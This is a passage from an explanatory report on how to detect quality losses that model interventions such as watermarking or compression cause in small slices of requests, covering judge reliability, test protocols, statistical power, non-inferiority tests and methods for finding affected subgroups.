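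Neither group is wrong. Most chatbot users are closer to the general readers, so a company may reasonably give those readers' taste more weight. But averaging over readers can hide harm, just as averaging over tasks can. If each person counted equally, the 28 trained readers would have made up about 5% of a combined panel. *The Reader is the Metric* similarly objects to treating a group's average rating as an objective measure of literary quality. The developer should report the two groups' results separately.

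### Model judges

AI judges are good at checking whether a text does what someone asked for. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a general 72-billion-parameter model scored 93.6 for correlation with the expected ranking on detailed writing requirements, close to the human annotators' 95.7. AI judges can also identify certain faults when the instructions define them precisely, as in the medical study.

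AI judges are much less reliable on literary quality. Tutone and colleagues asked people and an AI judge to rate the 200 stories for creativity out of five, without saying who had written them. People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, not a significant difference. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. If an intervention made the AI stories duller, such a judge might still give them full marks. Even among the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (0.01).

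In a side-by-side comparison, the judge cannot give both texts full marks, but it may still choose the worse one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) removed a section from good academic papers and had models write a replacement. As judges, two recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, chose the AI's section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judge scored both sections against a standard AI-written list of criteria, the AI's section won every time. Those criteria tended to reward coverage, so a section that restated the whole paper beat one that left things out on purpose. The researchers then had an AI revise the criteria until they favoured the published originals, and the human sections scored higher on new papers too.

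That method assumes the human originals are better, which will sometimes be false. There is some evidence for the new criteria, though. The researchers used them to train a model, then compared its sections with the untrained version's on their own papers. They preferred the trained model's sections by 16 to 2.

AI judges can also miss faults in poetry that experts catch. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six small open models write poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which follow strict rules of tone and rhyme, and score one another's work. Scholars then marked 150 of the poems. They gave those by Google's Gemma only 1.72 out of 5 for following the rules, partly because English words had strayed into the Chinese. The AI judges missed these faults, though they agreed fairly well with the scholars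 on whether Gemma's poems suited their theme (a correlation of 0.62). Each poem had only one expert reader, and stronger AI judges may do better than these small models.

Studies disagree about how well models can judge prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that leading models did little better than chance at picking the better-written text across five datasets of human preferences, and that smaller models trained on professional editors' changes did best. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general models came close to specially trained ones at judging creative writing. Jiang and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 between GPT-4o's overall scores and people's on many kinds of open-ended answers.

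A judge's bias towards AI writing can distort a comparison even when both texts come from an AI. An intervention can make a model's prose more typical of AI, and a biased judge could then score the damage as an improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI judge's strong preference for post-trained models' stories over a base model's.

A developer can easily check whether a judge suits a particular test by damaging some text on purpose. For example, an editor could take 50 good poems and, in each, replace the best word with a flat synonym or break the metre of one line. If the judge doesn't prefer the original to the damaged copy clearly more than half the time, then its finding of no difference between two versions of a model is very weak evidence that they write equally well. The same check works for human panels.

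### Rules for all three tests

In each protocol below, both versions answer the same prompts with the same settings, and the developer uses the first answer from each without picking good examples. Software randomises the order of the answers and hides which version wrote each one, both from the judges and from the staff who deal with them. Judges say which answer is better and whether the difference is slight or large, then give their reasons in two or three sentences that quote the text.

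Some extra pairs should serve as controls, as in Nemecek and colleagues' test, with both answers coming from the unchanged version. These show how often judges report a large difference when the developer has changed nothing. The medical study found that with some models, up to 40% of pairs of correct answers contained contradictory diagnostic claims, but it lacked this comparison for that result. For a watermark, the developer should also repeat the test with at least five keys.

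The numbers of prompts suggested here are starting points, since the right number depends on the smallest loss the developer wants to detect.

### A test for poetry

The developer collects 100 prompts, half taken from real requests with the senders' consent and half written by poets. The prompts should cover strict forms such as sonnets as well as free verse. Each version of the model generates ten poems per prompt. If the test concerns a watermark, all the watermarked poems use the same key.

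Three published poets or trained readers of poetry compare the first poem from each version and answer "Which is the better poem?" This costs $2,250 at the $7.50 per judgement that Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid for comparisons of quality. The question should not be about who or what wrote the poem, because a bad poem can still seem convincingly human. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five specialists ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work, which suited a study of detection. Agreement among the specialists was only 0.378, so each pair needs several judges.

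For strict forms, a specialist checks metre and rhyme separately, since a judge may forgive a broken line in a poem with a striking image. Then, for 20 of the prompts, new judges see all ten poems from each version as two unlabelled sets. They answer "Which set would you rather choose a poem from?" and count how many clearly different ideas each set contains.

### A test for style

A test of style needs writing to compare against, so the developer gathers 50 samples with a distinct voice, such as little-known published prose or work supplied by volunteers. Each version reads a sample and writes a new passage of 300 to 450 words in the same style. All versions work from the same summary of what should happen in the passage.

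Three trained readers and five general readers judge each pair, as in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, and the developer reports the two groups' results separately. These readers see the sample and answer "Which passage is closer in style to the sample?" Other judges, who have not seen the sample, answer "Which passage is better written?" The questions are kept separate because a faithful imitation of an awkward writer will be awkward. Style comparisons cost $10 each in that study, so having the trained readers answer the first question would cost $1,500.

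Short passages cannot show a habit that becomes tiresome over a whole book. For ten of the samples, each version should therefore write five pieces of about 2,000 words. A trained reader should read all five from each version, decide which set repeats itself more, and list the repeated phrases, rhythms and kinds of ending.

### A test for argument

The developer writes 100 questions that call for a reasoned answer. Half have an answer that specialists accept, and the other half are open to dispute. Each version answers every question three times, because a good or bad start can determine how the whole argument goes.

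Two subject specialists first read the answers one at a time, without seeing the accepted answer, and mark every false premise, misused term, contradiction and conclusion that does not follow. Software then checks the conclusions that have an accepted answer, so the developer can separately count answers that reach the right conclusion through flawed reasoning. An AI judge can do most of the marking, but only for the kinds of fault where it agreed well with specialists on a blind sample. In the medical study, those would have included invented terms but probably not misused ones.

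Next, three other specialists compare one answer from each version and answer the question "Which answer gives better reasons for its conclusion, whether or not you accept it?" Every judge should read both answers in a pair, so that a strict judge is equally strict with both versions. Otherwise differences between judges can hide the effect. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), all three readers scored every AI model's Korean essays above the students', but they ranked the models differently and the gaps ranged from 9 to 31 points. Readers like these would agree about a large loss but could easily disagree about a small one, which is what an intervention is likely to cause.

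The last part tests recovery from a bad start. For each of 20 questions with accepted answers, a specialist writes a plausible but misleading first sentence of an answer, and each version continues from it 50 times. Each version also answers the same questions 50 times without that sentence. If the changed version does worse only after the misleading sentence, it has become less able to correct a mistake. If it does worse by about the same amount with and without the sentence, the damage is more general.

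## How large a test must be to find harm in a small group

After choosing a slice and a way to measure quality, a developer must decide how many cases to collect. Many researchers never check whether they have enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### The minimum detectable effect

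The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would find with a stated power, here 80%. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate usually counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true loss were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true loss must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8.

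When users rate each answer as good or bad, the formula is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of good ratings and n is the number of ratings for each version. Because n is under a square root, finding a loss half as large takes four times as many ratings.

A study can therefore detect small effects across all its data but miss large ones in a single subgroup. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway a model's decisions, with 20 runs in each condition. The smallest difference it could detect was about 2 percentage points with all the runs combined, but about 44 points with the runs from a single condition.

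### Testing the slice or the average

Suppose an intervention lowers quality by d in a slice that makes up a share s of requests, and changes nothing else. The overall mean then falls by s × d. Turning the formula round gives the number of ratings needed for each version:

- to find the loss within the slice: 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²
- to find it in the overall mean: 15.7 × p(1 − p) / (s × d)²

If a slice makes up a share s of traffic, the overall test needs 1/s² times as many ratings as a test of the slice alone, or 10,000 times as many for a 1% slice. This assumes the developer can collect cases from the slice directly. If the developer has to find them in ordinary traffic, it must sample an average of 1/s cases to get each one, and the slice test's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1/s, or 100 for a 1% slice.

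For example, say 70% of ratings are good, 1% of all ratings are for poems, and an intervention lowers the share of good ratings for poems by 10 percentage points. Detecting that drop by looking only at poems takes about 330 poem ratings per version. A developer who relies on live traffic must collect about 33,000 ratings per version to get that many for poems, and detecting the drop in the overall mean would take about 3.3 million. A developer who writes poetry prompts and pays people to rate the results needs only the 330 poem ratings per version.

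The table applies the same arithmetic to a live test with 100,000 ratings per version. Such a test can detect an overall loss of 0.57 points. Each row assumes that one slice loses 10 points and the rest lose nothing.

| Slice's share | Fall in overall mean | Chance the overall test finds it | Ratings in slice, per version | Detectable loss in slice | Chance a test of the slice finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
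| 10% | 1 point | over 99% | 10,000 | 1.8 points | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 8% | 1,000 | 5.7 points | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 5% | 100 | 18 points | 34% |

The overall test is good enough to find the harm in the 10% slice. It almost always misses the harm in the 1% slice, which a test of that slice alone easily finds. Both tests will probably miss the harm in the 0.1% slice. If the slice test did find a significant loss there, the estimate would average about 17 points when the true loss was 10, because only estimates exaggerated by chance would reach significance.

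These figures assume that software sorts the requests perfectly. If a fifth of the "poems" were really something else, the loss measured in the slice would be 8 points, and finding it would take about 1.6 times as many ratings. The figures also assume that the developer fixes the sample size in advance. As *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes, stopping early after looking at interim results invalidates the usual calculation.

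The value of d should be the smallest loss worth preventing. Developers sometimes estimate it from a small pilot test instead, but that estimate is usually too noisy to plan with.

### How many ratings lie behind 20 million responses

In Google's live test of its watermark, n is the number of thumbs ratings, not the 20 million responses, and Dathathri and colleagues do not give it in the main text of their article. Rating rates for other chatbots allow a rough estimate. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated about 0.6% of turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found ratings on roughly 5% of the messages from a chatbot open to the public. If Gemini's users rated between 0.6% and 5% of the 20 million responses, they gave between 120,000 and a million ratings, or 60,000 to 500,000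 for each version.

With 70% of ratings good, the smallest overall loss the test could then have detected was between 0.26 and 0.74 points. The test would still have been sensitive, but much less so than one might expect from the number of responses. If users had rated every response, it could have detected a loss of 0.06 points.

Harm confined to poetry would have been harder to detect in the overall test. If poems made up 1% of ratings, approval of them would have had to fall by 26 to 74 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The same data would have contained 600 to 5,000 ratings of poems per version. A test of poems alone could have detected a drop of 7.4 points with 600 ratings, or 2.6 points with 5,000. Google may well have had the data for a useful test of poems, but the main text reports only the overall rates.

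This analysis assumes that people give ratings as they do in other products, but Google could replace that assumption with the actual numbers. More data still would not help with people who never rate anything. In the public chatbot, only 31% of users gave any feedback.

### Two hundred poems

A test with paid judges can be far smaller. When judges must choose between two poems, with no ties allowed, n independent comparisons can detect a preference that differs from an even split by at least 1.4/√n. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* uses this formula for choices between pairs of charts. With 200 comparisons, the difference is 0.099, so the test can detect a preference of about 60 to 40. It would cost $1,500 at the $7.50 per judgement that Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid. Detecting a preference of 55 to 45 would take 784 comparisons.

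A 60 to 40 preference against the changed version is a substantial loss. It would arise if that version wrote the worse poem for one prompt in five and did equally well on the rest (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%). If the change did harm on only one prompt in twenty, the preference would be 52.5 to 47.5, and a test of 200 comparisons would usually miss it.

Asking several judges about the same pair helps less than adding new pairs. A test with 100 prompts and three judges yields 300 judgements. If the judges agree about as much as the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study (0.41), those judgements carry about as much information as 165 independent ones, and the smallest preference the test can detect is 61 to 39. Google's side-by-side study, with 3,000 questions, could have detected a preference for explanations as small as about 53 to 47.

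AI judges are so cheap that a developer might prefer 10,000 of their verdicts to 200 human ones. More verdicts reduce random error but not the judge's bias. A judge slightly biased toward blander verse would therefore produce a highly statistically significant improvement that no reader would notice. Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests directly on such scores, and found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly.

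Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference as a remedy. People judge a random subset of the cases, software estimates the AI judge's average error on that subset, and the analysis corrects the overall result while allowing for uncertainty in the correction. The method needs at least 15 human judgements, and Arawjo suggests using it only if the squared correlation between the judge and people is 0.4 or more. At 0.4 the gain is modest, since even with unlimited AI verdicts, 100 human judgements give about the same precision as 167 would alone.

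### Comparing one slice with another

Testing whether an intervention hurts one group *more* than another is harder than testing whether it hurts a group at all. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. If a test is split into two equal halves, say native speakers of English and everyone else, the estimated effect in each half has a standard error √2 times that of the overall effect, because it rests on half the data. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again. The difference between the groups therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect, and detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample.

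Differences between groups are often smaller than the average effect. Suppose satisfaction falls by 2.5 points in one half of users and 1.5 in the other, so the average loss is 2 points and the difference is 1. The difference is half as large as the average loss and its standard error is twice as large, so finding it with the same power takes a sample 16 times as large. A test with 80% power to find the average loss would have only 10% power to find the difference.

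Gelman's factor of 16 applies when effects are fairly even across groups, not when harm is concentrated in one. If half the requests lose 4 points and the other half lose nothing, the average loss is 2 points, the difference between the halves is 4, and detecting either takes the same sample size. If the harm falls on a smaller slice, comparing that slice with the rest takes less data than the overall test. When all the harm falls on 1% of requests, the comparison needs about 1/99 as much data, because the other 99% provide a very precise baseline.

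The rule is therefore a reason to be pessimistic about finding mild unevenness, such as slightly worse answers for less fluent writers, but it doesn't justify leaving a small group untested when that group is at high risk of harm.

### Many requests from few people

The formulas so far treat every rating as independent. But someone who rates harshly tends to do so every time, and twenty ratings from one person say less about users in general than one rating from each of twenty people. If each user gives m ratings, and ratings from the same user have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

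1 + (m − 1) × r

This problem is worst for small groups, because a few enthusiasts may supply most of the ratings for a specialised task. Suppose the 1,000 ratings of poems per version in the table come from 50 users who gave 20 each, with a correlation of 0.2 between ratings from the same user. The factor is then 4.8, so the ratings are worth only 208 independent ones. The detectable loss rises from 5.7 points to 12.6, and the chance of finding a 10-point loss falls from over 99% to 61%. Collecting more ratings from the same users would hardly help, because at that correlation 50 users can never be worth more than 250 independent ratings.

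Dathathri and colleagues avoided much of this problem by assigning each query, rather than each user, to the watermarked or unwatermarked model. Harsh raters then lower both models' ratings by about the same amount. But people who used Gemini often would have seen answers from both models, so the test could not detect harm that builds up with use, such as answers that come to seem repetitive.

Test questions form clusters too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The standard error almost doubled for a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 questions in different languages.

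In the 2026 study *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness*, models edited computer code. The original plan was to treat repeated runs of 36 tasks as separate cases, but the analysis counted each task as one case. The minimum detectable effect for one model was then 34.9 points. The wording of the feedback appeared to change that model's success rate by 27.6 points, a very large effect if real, but the test could neither establish it nor rule it out.

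With very few clusters, even a corrected formula can mislead. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 clusters and calculated power by simulation. The study generated artificial data containing an effect of known size, ran the planned analysis, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how often the analysis found the effect. A developer can do the same with old ratings by changing some of the good ratings in a slice to bad ones.

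### Giving both versions the same prompts

When both versions answer the same prompts, as they can in a laboratory test, the comparison avoids the noise that comes from one version happening to get harder questions. In a paired comparison scored right or wrong, only the questions on which the versions disagree affect the error:

standard error ≈ √(share of questions with different results / n)

If each version answers a separate set of 1,000 questions from a slice and gets about half right, the smallest detectable loss in accuracy is 6.3 percentage points. It drops to 2.8 points if both versions answer the same 1,000 questions and their results differ on 10% of them.

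Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used pairing to detect a loss of 0.29 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B over some 20,000 questions. The standard error was 0.14 points. With separate sets of questions for each model, it would have been about 0.49, too large to detect the loss. Their results also include a case of dilution. Another compressed model's overall loss of 0.11 points was well within the range of chance, but a test that looked for the largest loss among six benchmarks was statistically significant. They tested many models, so that result could also be due to chance.

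Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to change, since questions on which the versions agree add nothing to the comparison. They ran an uncompressed model ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 of 12,032 questions that it always or never got right. Dropping these nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the answers that compression changed. This shortcut is risky for a developer looking for concentrated harm, because some of the discarded changes may have been on questions the old version always got right, where a new failure would do the most harm.

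Pairing helps less with poems and other open-ended writing, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from about 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller's paper gives 13.2 and 7.5 because it mistakenly reduces the variance by a third for a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, when its own formula reduces it by half.) Beyond ten answers per question, only adding questions lowers the detectable difference much further.

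Lowering the temperature would also make answers less variable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the system under test. It would also defeat the purpose of testing a watermark, because the model would have few choices left for the watermark to influence.

### Showing that a loss is small

A nonsignificant difference does not show that there is no loss, so a developer who wants to claim that an intervention is harmless needs a test that the intervention can fail when there is too little data. In a non-inferiority test, the developer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the true loss is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The developer then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The intervention passes if even the worst value in the interval is a smaller loss than the margin.

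An equivalence test adds a limit on the other side, so the whole interval must lie between a loss and a gain of the stated size. A non-inferiority test is usually enough when the concern is harm, because an improvement is not a problem. An equivalence test is better suited to a watermark that is claimed to change nothing.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small audio model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. It used a margin of 0.25 points, stricter than the 0.44 allowed by a common rule of thumb. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This was within the margin, so the systems passed as equivalent, but the interval also just excluded zero, which suggests a small real difference. The systems would have failed the test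 with a margin of 0.2.

Non-inferiority tests need a margin of about 2.5 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. With 1,000 ratings of poems per version, that margin is 5.1 points. Ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 6,500 ratings of poems per version, or 650,000 ratings of all kinds if poems are 1% of traffic. Setting a one-point margin for the overall average would not rule out a large loss on poems, because their ratings could fall to zero without lowering that average by more than one point.

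Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None had set a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six quoted the measured result in place of a margin. The samples were often large enough, and of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, only one had clearly used too few questions for a 2-point margin. But without a margin set in advance, a developer can describe almost any result as negligible after seeing it.

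Singh collected 1,707 paired comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among recent models from one vendor, 17% of comparisons could establish equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% could do neither. Among older models that volunteers had compressed, 69% of comparisons could do neither.

Singh also tabulates how many questions various benchmarks need for that margin. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typically needs 2,164, while GPQA, a much harder science test, needs 749. The number depends less on a benchmark's difficulty than on how often compression changes the result on a question, which happened on 14% of MMLU questions and under 5% of GPQA ones. Singh's question counts are too low for their stated purpose of testing equivalence. The formula provides 80% power for non-inferiority but only about 60% for equivalence. Reaching 80% for equivalence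 takes roughly 1.4 times as many questions.

Google's result holds up fairly well by this standard. If Google had set a margin of half a point for the overall rating, the watermark would have passed even with only 60,000 ratings per version. But the main text of the article states no margin and describes a nonsignificant difference as "negligible". Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the raters in Google's other study "saw no difference in quality", and it states no margin for its own tests.

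### When a test finds no failures

Some harms are rare enough that a test may not turn up a single case, for instance when a developer checks whether a chatbot ever encourages someone to stop taking their medication. Finding none in n conversations does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

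p = 3 / n

If a test finds no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 conversations without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The limit applies to the mix of conversations tested as a whole. A million requests with no failures would put the overall failure rate below 0.0003%. If only 1,000 of those requests came from people in a crisis, the limit for that group would be 0.3%, and if such people sent 100,000 messages a week, up to 300 of the replies could still be dangerous. Near-copies of one conversation should count once, for the same reason that repeated ratings from one user tell us less than the same number of ratings from different users. If reviewers or software catch only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

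## Estimating who is harmed and how many

A developer with enough data can estimate how an intervention affects different kinds of requests and users. The quantity to estimate is the conditional average effect, the average effect among cases that share certain features. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, define it as

τ(x) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among cases with features x

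Y(1) is the outcome a case would have with the intervention, and Y(0) the outcome it would have without it. The features x might be a prompt's language, its length and whether it asks for a poem. As in any A/B test, random assignment lets the developer estimate τ(x) as the difference in mean outcome between cases with features x that received the intervention and those that did not.

A conditional average effect is still an average, so it can hide harm. If average satisfaction with poems falls by 10 points, it may have fallen by 30 points for a third of the people who asked for them and not at all for the rest. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that averaging over unrecorded user characteristics can mask such differences.

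### Slices chosen in advance

The simplest method is to list the slices before the test and compare the two versions within each one. Suppose satisfaction falls by 8 points for poems and 5 points for short stories, each with a standard error of 4. (At 80% satisfaction, that takes about 200 ratings of each per version.) The loss on poems is just significant and the loss on stories is not. It would be a mistake to conclude that the intervention hurt poems more than stories. An interaction test checks that difference directly:

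z = (loss in slice 1 − loss in slice 2) / √(se₁² + se₂²)

For poems and stories this gives 3 / √(16 + 16) = 0.53, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. As the factor of 16 suggests, a nonsignificant interaction test is weak evidence that two slices had similar results.

When there are many slices, a single test can check whether their effects differ at all. For each slice, the developer takes the difference between its effect and the overall effect, divides by the slice's standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares. With 20 slices and no real differences, the sum averages 19 and exceeds 30.1 5% of the time. If one slice has a true loss of three standard errors and the others lose nothing, the sum averages about 28, below the 30.1 cutoff, so the test will miss the harm more often than not. A test of the harmed slice alone would detect it 85% of the time.

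Whether a change harms one type of task more than another can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose satisfaction falls from 90% to 80% for coding and from 50% to 40% for poetry. Both fall by 10 percentage points, so on that scale they are equally affected. But the odds of a good answer fall by 56% for coding (from 9 to 4) and by 33% for poetry (from 1 to 0.67), so on that scale coding is hit harder. Percentage points are usually the better choice for measuring harm, because they show what additional share of requests went badly. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

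### Pulling small slices towards the average

Small slices tend to produce the most extreme estimates because chance affects them most. A multilevel model corrects for this by assuming that the true effects in all the slices come from a common distribution. It then pulls each measured effect towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest version, the weight on a slice's own measurement is

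t² / (t² + se²)

where t is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects across slices and se is the standard error of the slice's measured effect. The overall mean gets the remaining weight.

In the poem example, the measured loss was 8 points, with a standard error of 4. If the overall effect is zero and t is 2 points, the weight is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the estimated loss is only 1.6 points. If the developer collected more ratings and still measured a loss of 8, the estimate would rise.

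| Ratings of poems per version | Standard error | Weight on the measured loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 points | 20% | 1.6 points |
| 800 | 2 points | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 3,200 | 1 point | 80% | 6.4 points |

Cutting the estimated loss from 8 points to 1.6 is right on average if the effects have a bell-shaped distribution. Among 100 slices like this one, the worst measured loss would average about 11 points, but the true loss in that slice would average only about 2, so taking the measurement at face value would exaggerate the harm about fivefold.

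The same formula can hide a serious harm. Suppose an intervention lowers the score on one slice in 100 by 20 points and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The spread of the true effects is again 2 points, so the formula shrinks a measured loss of 20 points to an estimate of about 4. But the measured loss is five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, even if it is the worst of 100. The estimate is too small because the formula is based on a bell-shaped distribution of true effects. Under a "horseshoe" prior, most effects are close to zero and a few may be large. A model with this prior shrinks small differences strongly toward zero and should leave most of a 20-point loss in place.

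Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off closely. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial of 1,202 lymphoma patients. It compared the rates of disease progression or death on two treatments using a hazard ratio, where a value below 1 favours the new treatment. The overall ratio was 0.66. In low-risk patients, who had only 40 such events, it was 1.17, which suggests harm. Every shrinkage method tested gave these patients a ratio between 0.68 and 0.89, which suggests benefit. The interval for the original estimate ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so nobody knows which estimate is correct.

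Wolbers and colleagues also simulated 1,000 trials of a treatment that did nothing for one subgroup, containing 30% of patients, and helped the others. That subgroup had the worst estimated effect in 51% of trials without shrinkage and 63–67% with it, so shrinkage was better at finding the subgroup. But it was worse at measuring the effect there. On average, its estimates implied that the treatment cut these patients' rate of progression by roughly 9% to 21%, when the true reduction was zero. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 73–93% of the time. Shrinkage reduced the average error over the 25 subgroups but increased the error in the one subgroup the treatment didn't help, which a comparison based only on average error would have missed.

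Shrinkage also assumes that, before the test, there is no reason to think some slices are more likely to be affected than others. This is false for a slice that the developer chose because the intervention seemed likely to damage it. If the developer has good reason to expect that lowering the temperature will hurt poetry, finding no effect on spreadsheet formulas shouldn't make them doubt a measured loss on poems. Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving such subgroups unshrunk. A developer looking for harm should do the same and, for the remaining slices, show the raw estimates beside the shrunken ones.

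Researchers have begun to use these models to study language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared performance on five tasks between novices who had a language model and novices who had the internet. The researchers estimated the effect on each task separately and with partial pooling, and chose a pooled model because it predicted left-out data better. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) estimates accuracy in small subgroups by pulling each result towards a prediction based on the subgroup's features. If this method were used to estimate the effects of an intervention, it would pull the effect on poems towards the effect on similar tasks, such as song lyrics, which makes more sense than pulling it towards the average effect across all tasks.

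*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to save money. Its method stops testing a model on a task once the estimate for the whole task is precise enough. This is risky in a search for concentrated harm, because the untested prompts may include the ones on which the model got worse.

### Causal forests

All these methods need someone to specify the slices. Wager and Athey's causal forest instead searches for them, using any features recorded before the test.

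1. Draw a random part of the data and divide it into two halves.
2. Use the outcomes in the first half to build a decision tree. The tree sorts requests by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt is longer than 50 words. The software picks the questions that make the estimated effects differ most between the resulting groups.
3. Sort the second half of the data with the finished tree. In each final group, subtract the old version's mean outcome from the new version's.
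4. Repeat this with many random parts of the data. To estimate the effect for a given request, average the estimates from the groups that the trees put it in.

Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it never uses the same outcome both to choose the groups and to estimate the effects. Suppose an intervention does nothing, and the software uses half the data to pick the worst of 20 groups, each measured with a standard error of 4 points. On average, that group will show a loss of about 7.5 points in the half used to pick it and no loss in the other half. Each tree splits the data anew, so each case can help choose groups in some trees and estimate effects in others.

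The method assumes random assignment, or at least that the recorded features account for any difference between the groups. It also assumes that every kind of request has a reasonable chance of getting either version, and that average outcomes change gradually as the features change. An ordinary A/B test meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful for chatbots, because a safety filter may block one prompt and allow another that differs by a single word. A forest that averages over similar prompts would obscure that difference.

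Forests also have trouble with large numbers of features. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the theory behind a forest's confidence intervals requires very few features. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty requires large samples, and cites simulations by Dandl and colleagues, designed to resemble a randomised trial, in which forests without honesty did better. A forest is therefore most useful for suggesting slices from perhaps a dozen features, such as language, prompt length and how often someone uses the chatbot.

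### Sorted group effects

Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated the effect for a few large groups rather than for every kind of case. Their method works with any kind of machine learning.

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Train a model on the first part to predict how much the intervention will help or harm a case, given its features.
3. Use the model to score every case in the second part, then sort the cases into groups, such as the fifth with the worst predicted effects, the next fifth and so on.
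4. Within each group, compare the actual outcomes of the two versions.
5. Compare the features of the worst-affected and least-affected groups to see who is in them.
6. Repeat with many random divisions and report the medians.

Dividing the data many times matters because a researcher who divides it only once may, even unintentionally, choose a division that gives the expected answer. However, taking the medians of the endpoints of many 95% intervals produces an interval with a guaranteed confidence level of only 90%.

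This method assumes much less than a causal forest because step 4 relies on random assignment, not on the quality of the predictions. In a simulation with no true effect, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that a forest's raw predictions varied widely between groups, while the effects re-estimated in step 4 were close to zero. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the groups' effects may not follow the predicted order.

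The method can still miss harm if the model can't predict which requests will lose points, because every group will then contain a similar mixture and show a similar effect. Large groups also dilute harm. If 1% of requests lose 10 points, the rest are unchanged, and the model correctly places all the harmed requests in the worst fifth, the average loss in that fifth is only half a point. The method allows groups of unequal size, so a developer worried about concentrated harm should look separately at the worst 1% or 2%, provided the test is large enough.

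### Slice discovery

Forests usually work with a table of recorded features, but the feature that matters may be in the text of the prompt. Automated slice discovery looks for it there. It first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for slices, which are clusters of texts with similar embeddings and similar errors, and describes each one. *CASPER* (2026) explains how an early method called Domino does this for images and other data. Domino compares each cluster's embedding with those of many candidate phrases and picks the closest match. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the standard practice is to find the slices in one set of data and measure their errors in another.

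Most of these methods look for one model's mistakes, but testing an intervention requires finding where performance changed. A slice may have a high error rate both before and after the intervention because its questions are hard. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for places where two language models perform differently, partly because generated text is often hard to mark as simply right or wrong. A developer could use the same approach to compare the old and new versions of one model.

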